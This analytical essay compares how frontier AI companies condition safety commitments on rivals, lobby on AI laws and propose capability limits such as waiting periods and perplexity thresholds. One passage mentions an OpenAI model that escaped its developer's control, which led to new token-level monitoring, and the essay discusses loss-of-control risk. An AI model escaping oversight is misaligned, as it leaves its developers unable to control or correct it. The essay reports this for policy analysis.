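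This explanation fits some items better than others. Anthropic says that parties to a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats, so how much security it needs against foreign hackers does depend on others. But a dishonest employee at Anthropic is equally dangerous whatever OpenAI does. Rivals matter to Anthropic's controls on its own staff only if those controls slow its research. Anthropic would have to show that they slow it enough to lose its position, and the table includes no estimate of that.

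### When Anthropic would have to wait

Appendix A of the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, and Anthropic intends the automated-research threshold to define that term.

In the "Anthropic in the lead" situation, the company has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This answers the objection that a company far ahead of its rivals has no need to race them.

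"Competitors have strong safety measures" applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can. This standard is fully conditional because Anthropic's duty arises from its competitors' precautions.

"General upleveling" applies to individual safeguards. If a competitor adopts one that is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. It won't necessarily delay anything in the meantime.

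The usual situation may well be that Anthropic has close rivals and at least one of them is careless, and none of this covers that case. Suppose Alder adopts Anthropic's policy, and two other developers, Birch and Cedar, have equally capable models. Birch has an excellent safety case and Cedar has none. Alder has no lead and can't say that every competitor is careful, so the policy doesn't require it to delay. It only has to try to copy those of Birch's safeguards that are practical for it. If Birch had the same policy, Cedar's carelessness would free Birch from having to delay too, so one careless developer can release all the careful ones. If all three adopted the policy before any of them had a strong safety argument, none would have to act first.

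*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the November decision in a share-offering document, and that the decision was based on what the company expects from future models. In a system card dated the day before, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Reaching the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to delay. The obligation also depends on evidence about its competitors, and because OpenAI's best models are so close to its own, Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor is about to follow.

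Even Anthropic's own position is hard to establish. Its risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a non-profit evaluator with access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

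Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's public assessment, saying the redacted information could speed up other developers. Its rivals have the same reason to withhold their own forecasts. If evaluators with private data can't determine which side of the threshold Anthropic was on, Anthropic will rarely have "clear evidence" about OpenAI. Standards that depend on such evidence will therefore seldom take effect unless outsiders can inspect every company.

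### Whether pausing alone would help

Anthropic defends the rewrite mainly on the grounds that a lone pause could make the world less safe. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

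Suppose three developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, it falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. The pause increases the overall risk only if it raises the other two developers' risk from 10 per cent each to more than 14.6 per cent, perhaps because they win the paused company's customers and spend the money on faster training.

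If the developer considering the pause is much more careful than the others, with a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk starts at about 20.6 per cent. The pause then increases the total risk if the other two developers' risks rise above just 10.9 per cent each. So the argument is far stronger for a developer that really is safer than its rivals. Since people tend to judge their own side leniently, a developer will probably find the argument more convincing than it should.

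The calculation assumes that each model adds its own risk, as when a model escapes its developer's control. Misuse can be different, because a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only one model that will give it. A careful developer's pause then changes little while a careless rival's model is available. The case against pausing alone is therefore stronger for misuse than for loss of control. Yet one of the widest gaps between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations is in automated research, where loss of control is a central worry.

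Some critics think Anthropic should not be in this race at all. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, and its chair Max Tegmark have criticised the company for racing towards AI that can build itself. The reply that others would race anyway is incomplete, because Anthropic affects how fast they go. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

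He thinks the influence a leader gains outweighs this disadvantage. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls such effects very strong. If he is right, rivals are likely to follow, so acting first disadvantages Anthropic less than the payoff table in the previous section suggests. The policy could then include more unconditional promises. The effect may be weaker for a long delay than for a practice that rivals can copy in a few weeks.

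Amodei makes one promise to stop that doesn't depend on rivals. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely. That condition is much harder to meet than the one in the 2023 policy, which would have required Anthropic to pause if particular safeguards were missing, even when it was confident of finding them later.

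### OpenAI's exception and its conditions

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a clause closer to Anthropic's 2024 footnote. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

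Public acknowledgement is probably the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can check whether it has happened. The duty to stay more protective than a competitor can still let a developer weaken its safeguards a lot. Suppose Alder's safeguards stop 95 per cent of dangerous requests and Birch's stop 40 per cent. Alder could drop to 45 per cent and still comply, and if Birch then fell to 30 per cent, Alder could fall to 35. Two developers that both accepted this condition could not lead each other to weaken their safeguards, since neither could go below the other, but a third developer that hadn't accepted it could lead both to do so.

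The judgement about overall risk prevents such a slide, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself. Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. Each step down may also look harmless on its own, because the rival's model is already available. OpenAI's clause is an exception rather than a conditional standard, because none of its conditions requires the company to restore its safeguards when the rival improves.

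It is uncertain whether the clause will last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was still applying the Preparedness Framework on 1 September, when it classified Astra as its first model with Critical capability, in this case for cyberattacks (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release, but a list of safeguards does not settle whether the company may relax them because of a rival.

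OpenAI's conduct in 2026 was stricter than the clause suggests. After the Hugging Face break-in, it made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system checks every token, the small unit of text that a model processes, and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. Constantin estimates that this requires roughly 20 per cent more computation, which is a lot for a measure that no law requires. But OpenAI acted only after an accident. The model that escaped had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated its abilities, a kind of mistake that can happen without any pressure from competitors.

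Google DeepMind came closer to a conditional standard in its February 2025 framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, arguing that they do much less good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and said that its own adoption might depend on theirs. The word "might" leaves Google DeepMind free to hold back even if the others comply. Meta's framework of the same month had no explicit clause for relaxing its obligations, but its test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. A capability that a rival had already released would therefore count for less, and Meta's obligations could shrink without the public announcement that OpenAI's clause requires.

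### The waiting period

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a law that would bar developers, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of later ones (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). A government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models that then do the same.

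Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it asks of everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. Like Alder's six-month wait, Anthropic's proposal passes the role-reversal test, but Anthropic already follows part of its standard alone, and only the rest is conditional.

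Researchers have estimated how much time these waits would gain. Lifland belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a model of how AI research might accelerate as AI does more of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), or AI far more capable than any human. The table shows Gould and Bostock's estimates for superintelligence and Lifland's medians for the rest.

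| Length of wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a wait of 60 |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |

The two analyses agree fairly well, but they are not independent evidence, because any error in their shared model would affect both. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in an AI model, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a developer could release a series of modest updates without triggering the wait and end up with a much better research tool. Lifland also stresses that the range of possible delays is wide.

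The delays are modest because research continues during the wait. According to Gould and Bostock, developers keep working with their best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had hoped slowing down would gain an extra year or two, but 126 days is about a third of a year. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, which it may not, gaining a full year would take a wait of roughly 174 days, or nearly six months.

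Lifland still supports the idea and thinks the 14-day version is worth having, partly as practice. A wait also gives a developer time to examine a new model before it can influence its successors, a benefit that estimates of delay leave out. Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much slowing is necessary. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, whereas Amodei rejects a pause.

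The same estimates give a rough idea of why Anthropic chose 14 days. Moving from 14 days to 60 would add about 89 days to the delay before superintelligence. If a similar figure applied to one company waiting alone, Anthropic could fall about three months behind an equal rival, which might be enough to lose the lead. But waiting only a week or two more would set it back much less, so competition is a better reason for stopping short of 60 days than for choosing exactly 14.

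Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says no safety incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if the company is not satisfied with its progress by then. Lifland estimates that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because other research continues. Its main value may be the security work. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

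Anthropic took these steps voluntarily, without waiting for its rivals to match them, but a six-week delay is little evidence of whether it could sustain a year-long one. Its reasons for choosing a 14-day wait will be easier to judge if other companies adopt longer ones. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind both moved to 60 days and Anthropic stayed at 14, fear of falling behind them could no longer explain its shorter wait.

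## What companies say about AI laws in public and in lobbying

A company can call for regulation in general without committing itself to any specific rule. Its requests to change a particular bill are better evidence of its views, because it knows what the bill would require of it. Records of these requests are incomplete, since some companies publish their letters and others lobby through trade associations. OpenAI's early lobbying on the EU's AI Act is unusually well documented because a journalist obtained the papers under freedom of information rules.

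### The EU AI Act

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that an agency should license the most powerful AI systems and be able to revoke those licences. He then toured world capitals calling for global regulation. But *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) showed that the company had been asking EU officials since 2022 to weaken the AI Act. The draft Act placed its strictest requirements, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI feared that this category would include all general-purpose systems, which can do many tasks.

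In September 2022 OpenAI sent officials a white paper requesting changes to the draft law. The draft exempted a provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had reason to expect misuse. OpenAI objected that this condition would reward providers for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt any provider that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it.

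OpenAI also asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text could pass for a human's, and to rely on labelling duties instead. It wanted to be able to update models for safety without a new formal assessment, as long as it withdrew any update that proved harmful. It also wanted narrower rules for hiring and education, so that a system that drafts job advertisements would not face the same duties as one that decides whom to hire.

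Some of these suggestions were good regardless of who made them, since a law shouldn't discourage developers from looking for misuse or delay a safety fix. The proposed exemption is more doubtful. OpenAI said it already did what the exemption required, so it could have avoided the high-risk duties without changing anything. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasts of its safety measures but refuses when legislators offer to make them the legal minimum. That is slightly unfair, because the exemption would have required some of those measures, but providers would mostly have judged for themselves whether the measures were adequate.

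Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk task, an unequal burden because these companies are often smaller than the models' developers. The US government made a similar case in October 2022, arguing that suppliers may not be able to see how customers use their systems, according to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022). That is true, but a small company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained the model. The fair solution is to give each company the duties that only it can carry out.

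The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had supported this separate category, and an expert at European Digital Rights concluded that the company "got what they asked for". But OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate because larger companies and the US government wanted much the same thing. The Act as adopted in 2024 has stricter duties for the most advanced models, so OpenAI has more obligations than its white paper had proposed.

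OpenAI replied that policymakers had requested its views, that the draft had changed substantially since then, and that it supported the EU's goal. ChatGPT came out in the eight months between the white paper and Altman's testimony, so the company may well have changed its mind. But in the month he testified, Altman also said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he later withdrew the warning. One can consistently favour a licensing agency and think the EU's law badly drafted, but the law Altman supported most strongly had not yet been written.

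### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a table of company positions on this bill and others. The summary below follows that table, except for Anthropic's position on New York's RAISE Act, which comes from the company's public statements.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal preemption (2025) |
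|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Sought changes, then gave cautious support | Criticised it, later supported it | Opposed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | None listed | Supported |
| **Google** | Opposed | Opposition from trade groups | Supported |
| **Meta** | Opposed | Opposition from trade groups | Supported |
| **Elon Musk, of xAI** | Supported | None listed | None listed |

Anthropic did not want a California AI bill to let the state enforce safety standards before a catastrophe had happened, and preferred to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, compares this position with Amodei's public statements. He had warned of large-scale destruction within one to three years and called for governments to create testing and auditing regimes. Legislators softened the bill, partly in response to Anthropic, and Amodei then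 wrote to the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei says he had "mixed feelings" about the bill because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take. He says that in a fixed list of requirements, even one in Anthropic's own safety framework, those that matter very little could easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. This is a reasonable objection to writing detailed rules early, but a weaker one to all enforcement before a disaster, since a penalty afterwards cannot undo the harm and a bankrupt company cannot pay it. Anthropic's requests did not match its warnings, but the change it wanted would have applied equally to its rivals.

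OpenAI argued that requirements such as outside evaluations and incident reports would hold back innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. Google and Meta also objected to the burden and wanted California to follow federal efforts. A company that objects only to state regulation should support the same duties in a national law. OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a federal law does include both independent audits and incident reports. This makes its 2024 objection look more sincere, though by 2026 some regulation was also much harder to avoid.

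Musk supported SB 1047, calling the decision "a tough call", although xAI was building large models itself. According to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, one of the three organisations that co-sponsored the bill was the Center for AI Safety, founded by Dan Hendrycks, who was also xAI's safety adviser. A company that is behind may favour a law that slows the leaders, but xAI would have had to obey this one too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so xAI never had to comply with it.

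### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, California legislators turned to transparency. Amodei says that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. He leaves out Anthropic's earlier criticism of RAISE. In June 2025, after New York's legislature had passed the bill, co-founder Jack Clark complained publicly that its definitions were unclear and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short. He also said that large fines for technical violations were a real risk to smaller companies.

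The bill's author, Alex Bores, replied that it applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computation for the final training of frontier models. He also pointed out that financial companies already had 72 hours to report cyber incidents. Bores was right that the bill did not cover small companies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in December 2025, so Anthropic may have had good reasons to support the final law after criticising the draft.

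Google and Meta left much of the opposition to trade associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association asked Hochul to veto the bill, and Tech:NYC, which Meta co-founded, also opposed it. A member company may not agree with every letter its association sends, but it can benefit from the association's arguments without having to defend them.

By July 2026 OpenAI was praising all three state laws. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), who runs the company's global affairs, lists the laws' essential parts as a published safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. He wants other states to copy these and avoid "policy creep", so OpenAI's praise for the laws is also an argument against stricter ones. Lehane adds that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources, particularly at start-ups, but that is a weak argument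 against frontier laws that mostly exempt start-ups.

### The fight over preemption

In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, without a federal law to replace it. OpenAI had already asked the White House in March for federal preemption of state AI laws, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) describes. Amodei opposed the moratorium as "far too blunt an instrument" (Quartz) and asked for a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

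Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* objected that Anthropic would face less competition if Amodei's preferred policies were adopted. A patchwork of state laws does burden small companies more than large ones. But Anthropic's biggest rivals can afford to comply just as easily, and a moratorium on state laws would have spared Anthropic the cost too. The objection is more persuasive for state laws that cover every company than for narrower ones like SB 53.

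Later proposals paired preemption of state AI laws with federal duties for AI companies. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a June 2026 House draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the draft would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, but House Democrats rejected it within hours.

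That same week, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law that would preempt state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate matters such as youth protection. Khan (2026), in a critique from the Institute for Security and Technology also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns about the timing, because SB 53 is already in force and many of the federal tests that would replace it do not exist. OpenAI says preemption should come once the federal framework is "in place", but mandatory testing would begin only when the federal evaluator had enough expertise. Congress could therefore end the state laws years before the tests began. A company that wanted strong federal rules, and not just relief from state laws, should accept a delay in preemption until the tests begin.

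Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy proposal that accompanied Amodei's essay, would let a federal law preempt state laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as the proposal. This condition is stricter than OpenAI's, but it makes Anthropic's draft the standard. The draft gives developers 15 days to report a serious security incident, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A federal law could therefore meet Anthropic's condition and still replace New York's 72-hour deadline with one of 15 days.

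In November Amodei went further, saying that federal law should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to exceed it in most areas, as quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Some people who don't sell AI models also argue for a single national rule. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the patchwork of laws on earlier digital technologies was costly and confusing.

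Companies and their executives also fund political groups on both sides. Leading the Future, which favours a national framework over state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations do not establish OpenAI's position, but they helped fund the campaign against Bores, who wrote a law that OpenAI was praising a year later. Meta set up its own groups to influence state elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

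### Who has to obey

Legislators can make the same duties strict or almost irrelevant for a company by changing who must obey them. Under the EU's rules, a model generally counts as general-purpose from 10²³ operations of computing, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Its developer then has some basic duties. The systemic-risk duties start at 10²⁵, a hundred times higher. In 2024, only "a handful of companies" made models above the higher threshold, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

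Suppose the invented developer Alder trains a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations used in training as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which gives 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Alder's small competitor Birch trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the same rule. As before, Alder has $10 billion in revenue and Birch has $20 million. Birch spends $60 million on research.

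| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| EU systemic-risk duties: 10²⁵ operations | Applies | Applies |
| California's most demanding duties: 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Applies | Does not apply |
| Anthropic's 2026 proposal: 10²⁵ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion | Applies | Does not apply |

The research-spending test in Anthropic's proposal closes a gap in California's law. A laboratory with billions from investors but nothing yet to sell would escape California's most demanding duties, but would be subject to those in Anthropic's proposal. The proposal would apply to Anthropic itself, but like California's law, it would exempt Birch however dangerous Birch's model is.

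Meta lobbied for open-source models to have exemptions from the Act, and the EU gives open-weight developers a limited one. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a free and open-source licence can exempt a developer from some basic duties, but not from the systemic-risk duties. If Birch published its model's weights, it would still have to assess and reduce the risks. If it had instead trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, using 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, publishing the weights could spare it some paperwork.

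Some duties implicitly exempt open-weight models. Khan points out that OpenAI's incident-reporting rule relies on developers being able to observe how people use their models, which they can't do once people run copies on their own machines. This favours open-weight developers over OpenAI. On the other hand, Khan calls OpenAI's proposed audits a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. The proposal does not specify the threshold for audits or who would pay for them, so no one can yet check OpenAI's promise to avoid unnecessary barriers for start-ups.

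### Company frameworks as templates for law

The state laws SB 53 and RAISE made large developers publish safety frameworks, which the leading developers were already doing. In June 2025, Amodei noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing safety policies although no federal law required it, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The EU's code of practice similarly asks developers of systemic-risk models to write a safety and security framework. The code is voluntary, but following it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. OpenAI says in *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) that it has been actively involved in implementing the Act, and it signed the code. Meta refused to sign.

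Legislators have good reasons to start from existing practice. They know a company can write a framework because several have. Khan thinks Congress could enact the transparency part of OpenAI's plan soonest, since it can copy existing documents. A legal duty also prevents a developer from quietly abandoning its framework when a competitor gets ahead. A law that lets companies choose their methods is less likely to force them to spend most of their effort on the wrong tests.

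But "tested practice" is too generous, because the companies have shown that they can write and follow these frameworks but not that the frameworks prevent catastrophes. The companies that wrote the first ones also have a head start on compliance, though probably a small one under SB 53, whose framework requirement applies only to developers above a revenue cut-off.

The larger benefit to developers is control over what they promise. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would write its own framework and report and decide what to redact, and the annual audit would check whether it had followed that framework. Suppose one developer, Alder, promises ten safeguards and delivers nine, while another, Birch, promises three and delivers them all. An auditor would fault only Alder. Such a law can therefore penalize ambitious promises, which gives every developer a reason to promise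 less.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, which shows how much a company can change its own framework. Legislators could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for all frameworks. They could also require companies to send the regulator an unredacted copy of each report, as Khan recommends. Companies that already meet the minimum would still find it easier to comply, but they could no longer set it themselves.

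### What the heads of the companies proposed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all published plans for regulating frontier models. Amodei's plan would restrict his own company, Anthropic, more than the other two plans would restrict their authors' companies. He wants regulation like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Outside evaluators would test models for four kinds of catastrophic risk, and the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic also proposes a system to rate evaluators and assign them to developers, so that developers can't choose lenient ones.

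This power could hurt Anthropic. According to Axios, cybersecurity fears led the US government to restrict access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models that summer, before it restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Amodei still called for mandatory testing again in November, along with embedded evaluators and the waiting period for new models. A company that wanted regulation only for its rivals would probably have lost interest once its own products were restricted.

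OpenAI's June plan would require developers, including OpenAI, to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, evaluate their most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI would have to publish the findings and its response. Khan concludes that "mandatory" here means something close to "advisory", and that the rule would be weakest when CAISI was busiest. The House draft implied a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with AI companies for staff.

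The plan would apply the same rules to OpenAI and its American rivals, so its main fault is weakness rather than asymmetry. But one part could burden some rivals more. Federal agencies could use a frontier system on government devices only if it had gone through a recognised safety evaluation. OpenAI already works with CAISI, while a foreign or open-weight developer may have no easy way to get an evaluation. Altman separately proposed a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries. OpenAI would have to meet the forum's standards, but American developers would probably have the most influence over them.

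Hassabis proposes a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would fund it, and developers would at first submit models for review voluntarily, so the plan would not initially compel Google to do anything. The reviews could later become a condition of selling a model, which would bind Google as well. But the companies funding the body could influence its rules before they became compulsory.

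Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive praised Hassabis's plan, and Clark called it "excellent". Large rivals are unlikely to welcome a plan that would hurt them, so their praise suggests that Hassabis did not design it to help Google at their expense. The praise doesn't show how the plan would affect smaller companies, and the large companies might all welcome a plan because it was lenient.

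A company also risks little by advocating a strict law that is unlikely to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Anthropic's support for the three state laws is therefore better evidence of its willingness to accept regulation than its call for a federal power to block models, although the state laws require much less. OpenAI's July praise for California's and New York's laws is weaker evidence, because both had already passed.

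Liability would be a more costly commitment for both companies. Neither asks for the most obvious favour, a rule barring lawsuits against developers that have complied with the safety law. OpenAI rejects "blanket safe harbors", but Khan notes that the company does not specify what standard of care a court should apply. Amodei proposes reasonable care as the standard, and wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to meet it, even if they have obeyed every regulation. Anthropic has so many customers that it would be among the companies most exposed to such lawsuits.

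## Measuring and testing one's own models and a rival's

A rule that limits dangerous AI models needs a way to measure them, and a developer can gain as much from the choice of measure as from the wording of the rule. Suppose the invented developer Alder gets strong models by training them on huge amounts of text, while its rival Birch gets similar results by giving weaker models further training on hard problems. A limit on how well a model predicts text would stop Alder first, and a limit on exam scores might stop Birch first. Each company could sincerely believe that the measure that favors it is the better one. Testers face similar choices about whose models to test and which results to publish.

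### Perplexity as a speed limit

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay of 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers measure their progress by perplexity and use it to set shared limits. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model reads a huge body of writing and repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token. If a test text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then:

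loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e raised to the power of the loss

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. This is the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1, so lower scores are better.

KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains that OpenAI reports its models' loss, the logarithm of perplexity, on its own internal source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual,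 the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1 and raised the probability that a model typically gave the correct token from 37 to 47 per cent. This modest gain in prediction came with a very large gain in what the models could do.

Under the proposal, developers would promise not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea on 30 November, but their post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to one that didn't (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Without a specific limit, nobody can tell whether the proposal would restrict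 OpenAI next month or only in several years.

Perplexity does have an advantage over the compute thresholds in existing laws. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who points out that AI research seems to be speeding up largely because developers use computation more efficiently. Perplexity would reflect such gains, which a compute threshold misses. It has also remained informative while many benchmarks became obsolete, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

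### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

One limitation is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers. The table compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capability index, where higher is better. The figures come from Kaplan's post, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

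| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Anthropic's own models show the same thing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

With these figures, the choice of measure could also decide which rival a limit stops. Suppose Alder had built GPT-4.5 and Birch had built o3. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped Alder's model and allowed Birch's, although Birch's was more capable by Anthropic's index. A limit at 145 on that index would have done the reverse.

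Kaplan also objects that a company can change its loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. Under a limit, a developer would want its models to look worse at prediction than they are. One way to do this is to cut text into longer tokens. Suppose a model's losses on a text of 1,000 tokens add up to 760, or 0.76 per token. If the developer cuts the same text into 800 tokens, and the model predicts the whole text equally well, the loss rises to 0.95 per token. A model capable of new mathematics would then score between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Measuring the loss per character would prevent this, but a developer could still choose an unusually unpredictable text for the test.

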